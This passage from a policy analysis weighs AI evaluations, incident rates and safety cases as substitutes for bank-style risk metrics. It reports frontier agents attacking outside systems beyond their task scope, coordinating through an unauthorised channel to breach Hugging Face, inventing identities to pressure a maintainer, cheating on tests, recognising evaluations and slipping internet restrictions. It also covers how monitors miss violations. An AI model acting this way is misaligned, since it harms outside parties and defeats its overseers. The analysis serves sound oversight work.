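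Those percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The trial therefore rules out a very large effect on beginners but not a moderate one. Researchers would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6% to 12%.

The researchers also pooled the results of the individual tasks, an analysis they chose after seeing the data. It suggested that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74, a reduction of about a quarter, to 2.62. A risk model that multiplied this factor by others would carry this whole range into its result.

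A trial like this would be hard to game, because the developer would have to change what volunteers achieve at a laboratory bench. But trials are slow. This one ran in the summer of 2025, and developers had replaced the models by the time the results appeared. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have been published. The design also compares having AI with not having it, so it does not rank developers. An uplift trial is therefore more useful for checking whether the quicker tests are valid than for supervising a company every quarter.

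### What a model tends to do

Propensity tests measure how often a model does something it should not, even though it could do the task properly. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI reports the opposite order in its own test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did.

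Both results can be correct because the tests put the models in different situations. But a supervisor who received only one figure would conclude that the newer model was safer if it came from OpenAI, or more dangerous if it came from AISI. A score of zero is also hard to interpret without the number of runs, because a model that misbehaves in none of 100 runs could still have a true rate of about 3%.

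OpenAI designed its test after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Any developer will try to remove a failure that has embarrassed it, so past failures become a worse guide to the next one. AISI considers finding failures that no earlier model has shown an open technical problem. A propensity rate is therefore easiest to improve for failures that people already look for.

### Tests that wear out

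AISI's collection of shorter hacking tasks shows how quickly a good test becomes useless. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, and accepts that the resulting time horizons understate what the models can do.

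AISI also spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which has automated defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. On 1 December AISI announced that two had done so. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

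On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero, and its successor scored 100% within months. A dozen runs are enough to establish a difference this large, since 12 successes in 12 runs put the true rate above about 73%, but a supervisor would have had almost no warning. A test can't rank models if they all fail it or all pass it, and the period in between may be very short. By contrast, a bank's capital ratio can fall gradually, from 12% to 11% and then to 9%.

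OpenAI considers that Astra has reached the ceiling of ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and of two benchmarks unrelated to hacking, FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics problems) and ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar interactive puzzles). In a July note on metrics of model ability, METR (2026) expects many benchmarks based on human performance to stop being useful as models improve. Results also depend heavily on the choice of test. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 42.4% on ExploitGym, which tests much the same skill.

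### The same model, different scores

The score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, manages its memory and controls when it stops. On the day Astra launched, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% with one that used memory features OpenAI had designed. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the score with the tailored one is probably closer to what a determined user could achieve. A banking rule can ignore this choice because a loan's performance does not depend on which bank examines it.

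Token limits cause the same difficulty. AISI found that about 8% of its hacking tasks were solved only when models could use 10 million tokens or more, and that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. Limits also affect how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of a large allowance. AISI's remedy is to report a curve of scores at different limits and look for the point where extra tokens stop helping. The curve is less misleading than a single score, but legislators who want a threshold will still have to pick a point on it.

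Some tests contain errors. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI updated FrontierMath to address errors in 42% of the problems, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. On Zero Energy, a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking task that AISI misconfigured so that nobody could solve it. The model tried so persistently to get round the problem that it ran code on an outside service and attempted to reach AISI's own systems.

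Models may also have seen the answers in training. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the old software flaws in ExploitBench, so it also built a new internal version of the test, labelled "June–August 2026". Pooling many tests makes a flaw in any one of them matter less. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend. But most of those benchmarks measure how well a model builds an attack from a known weakness, so the index is much less informative about how well it finds new ones.

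### When a model recognises the test

Some banks shrink their balance sheets just before the reporting date for their ratios and expand them again afterwards. Supervisors can respond by asking for daily averages. Evaluation awareness creates a similar problem for AI testers, except that they may not know when it is happening. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, which would make its propensity score too good. It might also hold back an ability, which would make its capability score too low.

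Models have noticed that they were being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its September results on Astra. OpenAI accepts in its report on Astra's safety that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can establish. Hiding a test from a model is difficult. In an experiment that AISI describes, an AI agent in an isolated environment worked out AISI's name and identified one of the people running the experiment, despite measures to prevent this.

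A better evaluation score can be a bad sign. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating partly reassuring, because a company that detects and reports such behaviour would probably notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

Tests that resemble real work reduce the problem because they contain fewer clues that they are tests. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 tasks its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But only the developer has those tasks, and METR doubts that any ordinary test before release could show whether a model had learned to evade monitoring. It thinks evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

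### Thresholds that developers mark themselves

Developers use capability thresholds to turn test results into decisions, and each developer writes its own. A model reaches "Critical", OpenAI's highest level for hacking, roughly if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a goal. OpenAI concluded from its own investigation that Astra meets this threshold. Among other things, the model had built an attack that escaped a web browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.

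Outside evidence mostly supports OpenAI's rating. On Zero Energy, the models had a goal and no hints, and CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI's observations support the rating. But Irregular, a security company that tested the model on real software, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra left most Medium and Hard challenges unsolved and solved none at the highest level, Elite. Whether Astra could attack "many" hardened systems depends on what number OpenAI considers to be many. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading in this case, but a competitor with the same results could decide that its model had not met the threshold.

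Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past disasters. Neither definition gives a number for "significantly". If the novices in the biology trial really did 1.4 times better with AI, Anthropic would have to decide whether that was enough. In May 2025, before it adopted these names, it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant level, though it had not concluded that it had. A supervisor who saw that two companies had each crossed one threshold would learn little about which was more dangerous.

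### What outside testers can put right

Independent testers could fix several of these faults with money and a common procedure, but two would remain largely beyond them.

| Fault | What an outside tester can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Too few runs | Repeat the test and publish the interval | Very little, if somebody pays |
| Different harnesses and token limits | Run every company's model in the same setup, at several limits | Each model might do better in a tailored setup |
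| Flawed or leaked questions | Read the transcripts, keep questions secret and replace them | Mistakes nobody has noticed |
| Cheating | Apply one published rule for counting it | No count gives the model's true ability |
| Saturation | Build harder tests | New tests may last only months |
| Evaluation awareness | Use realistic tasks and compare them with records of ordinary use | Nobody can yet confirm that a model behaves the same when unobserved |
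| Thresholds that developers define | Judge every company against one definition | Officials still have to decide which level is too dangerous |

Every model AISI tested tried to cheat. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI could not rely on asking the models about their cheating, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. Its staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and AISI warns that pressure to keep up with quick releases may leave too little time for that work.

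Even competent testers depend on the developer for access. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards and let METR read the model's unedited reasoning, which ordinary customers can't do. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that rested on private information. Before Astra's release, OpenAI promised to test the model with government agencies and "select AI safety organizations", so the company chose some of its own testers.

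Outsiders can reproduce evaluation results without the developer's agreement if the model is published for anyone to download. AISI and CAISI, the American testing office, jointly assessed one such model, the Chinese Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American models at hacking. For a closed model, an outsider can reproduce a result only if the developer agrees or the law compels it to. EU law does this by giving the European Commission the power to run its own evaluations. No US state law gives officials an equivalent right, so American testers still depend on the company's permission.

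## Incident rates as a substitute for loss histories

Evaluations record how a model behaved in test situations. A record of what has gone wrong in practice would be closer to a bank's loss history. Operational risk in banking is a good comparison. It is the risk of losing money through fraud, mistakes, lawsuits or failed computer systems, rather than through loan defaults or falling markets. These events resemble AI incidents because they vary widely, embarrass the firm, and may stay hidden for months. Bank supervisors still convert them into a capital requirement.

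### How banks turn mishaps into capital

The formula in the Basel Committee's *OPE25 Standardised approach* starts with a bank's size. A "business indicator", calculated from three years of the bank's accounts, stands in for the amount of business that could go wrong. The size component is 12% of the first €1 billion of this indicator, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of the rest. The bank then multiplies its average yearly operational losses over the past ten years by 15 and compares the two results:

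*multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (15 × average yearly losses ÷ size component)⁰·⁸)*

*capital charge = size component × multiplier*

Here *e* is about 2.718. A bank with a business indicator of €2 billion has a size component of €120 million plus €150 million, or €270 million. Its charge depends on its losses as follows:

| Average yearly losses | Multiplier | Capital charge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | €146 million |
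| €9 million | 0.83 | €224 million |
| €18 million | 1.00 | €270 million |
| €36 million | 1.24 | €335 million |

Ten years without a recorded loss would cut the charge by only about half, to €146 million. Doubling the losses from €18 million to €36 million would raise it by only 24%.

Much of the standard concerns record-keeping. Banks must record every loss of €20,000 or more and be able to sort losses into seven types, such as external fraud or system failures. They note when each event happened, when they discovered it and when it reached their accounts. Losses with one root cause count as one event, so a data breach that leads to fraud against thousands of customers is a single entry. A bank needs its supervisor's permission to drop an old loss from the record. If its records don't meet the standard, the multiplier cannot go below 1, so a bank cannot lower its capital requirement by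 failing to record losses.

Banks also pool their data through ORX, a member-owned non-profit association. In its first five years ORX collected 63,554 events from 36 institutions, according to *ORX report rounds up loss events for members*. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) covers 79 banks and uses a database of 1,292,110 events with gross losses of €674 billion. Total losses fell to a five-year low in 2025, but the severity of technology and infrastructure failures nearly tripled.

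Regulators still disagree about whether past losses should affect the charge. The Basel Committee lets countries fix the multiplier at 1 for every bank. ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* shows that Australia, the EU and the UK do this, while Canada, Switzerland and Singapore use loss history. The British regulator considers rare, very large losses a poor guide to future ones, partly because they differ so much from one another. It also objects that a loss from nine years ago counts as much as one from last year. If the bank with average losses of €18 million paid €180 million to settle one lawsuit, its charge would rise to €335 million and stay there for a decade, even if it had since changed its business. Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) reports that US agencies proposed a charge for the largest banks that does not use the banks'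 own models.

Some countries ignore a bank's loss history when setting its capital requirement but still make the bank publish ten years of losses. Regulators there think the data are worth having but not reliable enough to set a requirement by formula. The same approach may be right for AI incidents.

### Who has to report an AI incident

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) that leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true, such as a cyberattack without human oversight that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth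 is a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls, which counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. California's definition is the same. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, notes that late amendments brought New York's law closer to California's, though the two still differ in ways that affect compliance.

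The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, gives more detail on the AI Act's duty to report "serious incidents". The code sets a lower threshold of harm than the American laws do, and shorter deadlines for some events.

| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | The four critical safety incidents | The same four | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches |
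| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from when the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| If lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate rule |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
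| What the public gets | An anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 | An anonymised yearly summary from January 2028 | No regular summary |

The states exempt the reports from public-records requests. California's office can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, according to the law as published on Counsel Stack. It accepts reports from both developers and the public through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027. Nobody outside government can yet count the incidents developers have reported, and the summaries will not show which developer had which incident.

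Enforcement is also weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. New York can fine a large developer, defined as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, up to $1 million the first time it fails to report an incident and up to $3 million after that. The first fine is therefore less than 0.2% of yearly revenue, and the bad publicity from an incident could easily cost more.

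### What the public databases count

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents from public sources. Editors of the non-profit AI Incident Database review news reports that people submit and group those about the same event. The OECD runs a monitor that uses software to sort news articles. The 2025 edition of Stanford University's *AI Index* took its count from the AI Incident Database, which listed 149 incidents for 2023 and 233 for 2024, a rise of 56%.

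That rise could reflect more use of AI or more reporting of incidents. If people used AI twice as much in 2024 as in 2023, incidents per use fell by about a fifth. If twice as many journalists wrote about AI, the true number of incidents might not have changed. An event enters the database only if somebody notices it, connects it with AI and publishes an account that an editor sees. A fake video of a celebrity easily meets those conditions, but an agent that exceeds its permissions inside a developer's network would go unrecorded unless the developer disclosed it. The databases also combine self-driving car accidents, fraud and bad advice from chatbots, so their totals are of little use for judging any one frontier developer.

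AI also lacks an agreed equivalent of banking's seven loss types. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of observed and possible risks, contains many overlapping entries, which Jackson and colleagues take as a sign that AI risks are less standardised than those in other fields. Two analysts could put the same event in different categories and arrive at different trends.

### The incidents of 2026

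The year's best-documented incidents came from tests, and the organisations running the tests disclosed most of them.

Anthropic announced on 30 July that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

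OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July during a test of hacking ability. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

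OpenAI also disclosed in September that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press. One case involved access to a Medicare portal, and OpenAI was late in notifying the government.

The fullest account is AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), which covers the British institute's own testing. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, both in one run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the volunteer in charge to approve it, but he refused. One agent also left public instructions that later agents found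 and used.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They found no resulting harm. But the alert came from general network monitoring, since nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran. AISI is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

Bank rules on recording dates would be useful for counting AI incidents. Anthropic's first breach dates from April and became public at the end of July, so a count of April's incidents made in May would have been too low. Insurers face the same problem and set money aside for claims on past events that nobody has reported yet. An AI supervisor would have to revise each quarter's count for several quarters, and a sudden rise might only mean that someone had searched old logs.

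It is also doubtful that the state laws cover these events. None of the events is known to have killed or injured anyone or caused $1 billion of damage, which leaves only the category for deception. The agents in AISI's test deceived outsiders, not their developer. OpenAI's agents did get round a restriction their developer had set, but lawyers could dispute whether the test was designed to provoke this and whether the behavior showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California's January summary might therefore omit every incident described here. Khan warned in June that the phrase "critical safety incident" had no settled meaning. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits these events better, although regulators would still have to decide how serious the events were.

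### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's report differs from the other disclosures because it gives a clear number of runs to divide by:

*10 ÷ 122 = 8.2%*

The 95% interval for the share of runs with an unauthorised action is about 4.5% to 14.4%, or between one run in 22 and one in seven. The observed rate also differed between models. Of AISI's 122 runs, nine of the 43 with Mythos 5 (21%) included an unauthorised action, compared with one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of 44 with the other five models.

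Those intervals assume that the runs were independent, but later agents used what an earlier one had left behind, and AISI says that most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity. The Basel rule for losses with a common cause would group these actions into a handful of events. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than 4.5% to 14.4%, and the comparison between models is less reliable than it looks from the percentages.

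The choice of unit matters as much as the interval. About 58% of the agents in the Hugging Face breach joined the attack, but counted by evaluation, the breach was one incident among all the tests that OpenAI ran that summer. Both figures are correct, and a developer that could choose would report the second because it gives a lower rate.

AISI's rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. Its agents had open access to the internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking, which customers cannot do. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond its task to succeed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that models with safety training would not need that instruction. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

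The 8.2% figure would transfer badly to ordinary use. If customers ran agents a million times a day and 8.2% of runs went wrong in this way, there would be 82,000 such events daily. AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, so the ordinary rate must be far lower, but no published figure shows how much lower. Some of AISI's conditions are also common inside developers, whose staff use models with fewer restrictions than customers do, so the rate for internal use might be closer to AISI's than the public rate is.

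### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer repeated AISI's test with the safeguards on and saw no incident in 1,000 runs. The highest true rate that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of:

*(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003*

A thousand runs without an incident only put an upper limit of about 0.3% on the incident rate. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after *n* such runs is 3 ÷ *n*.

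| Runs without an incident | Upper limit on the rate | Incidents per million runs at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A developer whose customers run agents a million times a day could pass the 1,000-run test and still have 3,000 incidents a day. The true number may well be zero, but 1,000 runs are too few to establish that. Even bounding the rate at one incident a day would take three million runs, which would cost about $500 million at $168 each, the typical cost of a successful run on AISI's hardest range.

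Ordinary use produces millions of runs at no extra cost, so its logs are a better source of data on rare events than tests are. But the logs help only if somebody detects the incidents. If the developer's monitoring catches half of them, 1,000 runs without an alert put the upper bound on the true rate at 0.6% instead of 0.3%. AISI detected its incident because data left the system in an unusual way, and an agent that did the same less conspicuously might have finished its runs unnoticed.

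### Near misses

Supporters of incident counts can answer that a supervisor should not wait for losses, because events that almost caused harm are more common and often have the same causes. Aviation is their best precedent. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Since 1976 pilots and controllers have been able to report such close calls confidentially to NASA, which removes the names and circulates the lessons to the whole industry.

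AISI's incident was a near miss in this sense. AISI says that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented success, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. It has since decided to restrict internet access in its simulated networks, monitor runs as they happen and check that agents can solve each task in the intended way. Other testers could adopt the same measures without knowing whether the true rate was 4% or 14%.

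But reports to NASA's system are voluntary, and NASA warns that their number does not show how often a problem occurs. Aviation accident rates are calculated by dividing accidents by flights or flight hours, which airlines have to record anyway. Near-miss reports help investigators find causes, but supporters of AI incident rates sometimes expect them to provide rates as well.

Falling counts of small events can also mislead. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. A panel led by the former Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had taken falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Preventing slips and falls did little to prevent explosions, because they have different causes. In AI, an agent cheating on a test and a model helping someone make a weapon may also have different causes.

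Incident rates can rank developers in the wrong order of risk. One hypothetical developer has 100 incidents a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in catastrophe. Another has ten, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance. The first has ten times as many incidents, but its yearly chance of catastrophe is about 0.1%, compared with 1% for the second. To rank them correctly, a supervisor would need to know how likely each developer's incidents are to become catastrophes, and there is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate this. Banking has the same problem on a smaller scale, which is why the British regulator does not rely on loss history even though banks have pooled data on well over a million events.

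### When honest reporting looks like danger

A count of reported incidents depends on how hard a company looks for them. Suppose one developer has 100 incidents, detects 80% of them and reports all 80. Its rival has 200, detects 30% and reports all 60. The rival appears safer although it has twice as many incidents, and it could appear even safer by cutting its monitoring budget.

Banks have some of the same incentives, since each recorded loss can raise their capital charge. But a bank's accounts show the money it loses, and auditors can compare the loss database with the books. An AI incident that costs the developer nothing appears only in the developer's logs, if it keeps them.

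Aviation deals with the problem by protecting people who report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI developers would waive penalties for incidents they reported promptly and keep heavy penalties for incidents they hid. But this kind of protection usually comes with confidentiality, and incident rates can't be used to compare companies unless each rate can be attributed to a company. A regulator could publish each developer's rate but keep the details of individual incidents confidential.

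### What a comparable rate would need

An incident rate would need four things to partly replace a loss history, and no AI reporting scheme now has all four.

An incident rate needs a definition of "incident" broad enough to catch frequent events. A threshold of 50 deaths will hopefully never be met, so the recorded rate would stay at zero. The equivalent of the €20,000 floor for bank loss data might be any action by an agent against a system or person outside its task, whether or not it caused harm. Supervisors would also need a grouping rule so that a chain of connected actions, like most of the 17 by Mythos 5, is not counted as separate failures.

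An incident rate needs a denominator, such as agent runs or hours, broken down by the conditions that matter most, which are whether customers or staff were using the model, which safeguards were on, and whether the agent could reach the internet. Without this breakdown, a developer could halve its rate by adding millions of harmless customer chats to the total. California and New York already require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A count of internal agent runs would fit in those summaries, and according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's new office can write rules.

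Using incident rates this way requires an estimate of how many incidents the developer misses. An outside tester could plant staged violations in the logs or in live systems, without warning the monitoring team, and count how many it caught. If the team caught 40 of 50, its detection rate would be about 80%. A developer that recorded 24 real incidents in two million agent-hours would then have an estimated 30, or 15 per million agent-hours. Allowing for chance in the 24, the 95% interval would run from about 10 to 22 per million. The correction would reward developers for good monitoring, since a team that caught only 10 of 50 would have its recorded count multiplied by five. Staged violations resemble known failures, however, so the estimated detection rate would be too high for new kinds of failure.

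Finally, someone outside the company has to check the records. Khan argues similarly that, because developers may redact trade secrets and security details from safety reports, a regulator should hold a complete, confidential version to see what is missing. For incidents, an examiner could draw a random sample of agent runs, read the logs and look for events that the developer should have counted. If a sample of 1,000 runs contained three incidents and the developer had reported one per 10,000 runs, the examiner would have good reason to distrust the developer's figure.

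## Safety cases and stress tests as substitutes

Incident records show an examiner what has already gone wrong. In several older industries, officials also require the operator to argue in writing, in advance, that nothing serious will go wrong. This argument is called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

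### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a top claim, for example that an offshore oil platform is safe enough to operate with 200 people aboard. The operator divides this into sub-claims, such as that gas leaks are rare and that everyone could escape a fire, and keeps dividing until each claim is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a valve's test record. The operator also states its assumptions (for example, that a rescue ship is always within an hour's sailing) and records its unresolved doubts. Engineers call these doubts defeaters because any that prove right would invalidate part of the argument. Many engineers draw the argument in goal structuring notation, a standard set of boxes and arrows that shows which evidence each claim depends on.

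Safety cases developed in Britain. After a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, Parliament introduced licences for nuclear plants, and operators had to satisfy government inspectors that their designs were safe. In 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended safety cases for the whole offshore industry, and under 1992 regulations an operator cannot run a platform until the regulator accepts its safety case. The operator has to argue that the platform is safe, and the regulator looks for flaws in the argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early proposal to divide the work the same way in AI, with developers explaining why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

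### An AI example

In November 2026 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, agreed to examine four claims about OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the claims, which could serve as the middle layer of a safety case. The top claim might be that no model is working against OpenAI's intentions, during training or internal use, without the company noticing. The doubts in the table are illustrative.

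| Apollo's claim | Evidence it can examine | A doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training did not reward subversion | Training data, records of changes made during training | A harmless-looking reward may still favour hiding mistakes |
| 2. Strong tests and attacks do not bring out subversion | OpenAI's results and Apollo's own tests | The model may recognise a test |
| 3. No model has attempted subversion in internal use | Behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged | An attempt that the monitors missed leaves no flag |
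| 4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | The monitoring systems themselves | A model may act without writing down its reasons |

A million internal runs without a flag from the monitors would support the third claim only if the fourth is true, because a monitor that can't detect anything would also flag nothing. If Apollo then built a model that concealed its reasoning, and the monitors missed it, the fourth claim would fail and the third would lose its support. The top claim would then depend only on training records and tests, and an examiner would know what evidence to ask for next.

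*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a longer safety case for an imaginary developer, RobotCorp, building on an earlier case by Google DeepMind. The top claim in the RobotCorp case has a target of 1 in 10,000. The researchers list as a defeater the objection that nobody has derived this number or assessed how much confidence it deserves, and they mark it as open and of moderate severity. They give high severity to the objection that an AI system might act faster than its overseers can respond, even if it is bad at hiding.

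They warn that open defeaters do not necessarily mean the case will fail, because RobotCorp relies mainly on oversight and other safeguards, and less on the model being unable to do harm. This is a fair answer to doubts about what the model can do, but a weaker one to the doubt about speed, which concerns the oversight itself.

### What an inspector could count

A safety case is mostly prose, but it includes some numbers that an outsider could check. The first is the share of a model's activity that is monitored. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the system OpenAI expanded after the Hugging Face breach. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which adds about 20% to the computing power needed for whatever they monitor. Lehane's *The AI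 policy window is open. We need to act* (September 2026) called the monitoring of Astra "universal". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which covers frontier models in general, claims monitoring in all internal deployment settings that use tools and in "most" deployment settings overall, which could mean 60% or 99%.

The second number is the detection rate on staged violations. If monitors cover 99% of activity and catch 95% of the staged cases, the share of violations they miss is:

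*1 − (0.99 × 0.95) = 5.95%*

The monitors would miss about one violation in 17, and that estimate is optimistic because it assumes that violations are spread evenly over all activity. If a fifth of them happened in the unmonitored 1%, perhaps because an agent has the most freedom there, the monitors would miss 24%. Real violations may also be harder to recognise than staged ones. If the monitors caught only 70% of the real violations in the activity they cover, they would miss 31% overall, even with violations spread evenly.

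A safeguard can score well in a test and still offer weak protection against persistent users. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that a new monitor stopped its o3 and o4-mini models from answering dangerous biological questions 98.7% of the time. According to Sharma (2025), in *OpenAI adds new safety net*, the test used 309 unsafe conversations that testers had flagged after about 1,000 hours of work, so the monitor missed four. The 95% interval for its miss rate runs from about 0.4% to 3.3%. Liberal.gr's *OpenAI* reports that the company acknowledged a more serious limit. The test did not account for people who try a new prompt after the monitor blocks them. If each new prompt had an independent 1.3% chance of getting through, someone who tried 50 would have a 48% chance of succeeding at least once.

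Measuring how long outside testers need to defeat a model's safeguards takes persistence into account. AISI reported in December 2025 that its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's biological safeguards, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. These times are easy to compare, but if the first person to find a method publishes it, the next may need only minutes.

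The number of unresolved objections is also easy to check. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the contractor, BAE Systems, had left more than 40% of the hazards in the aircraft's safety case "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and had not made this clear to its customer. He blamed a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway, but a count of open hazards on the first page would have been hard to overlook.

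Finally, an inspector can measure how long a shutdown takes. In September, a research model at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that monitors detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

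In November it announced Control Room, which blocks further output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each research job has an identification number, which the software running the model checks with Control Room. If Control Room goes down, the software refuses every request.

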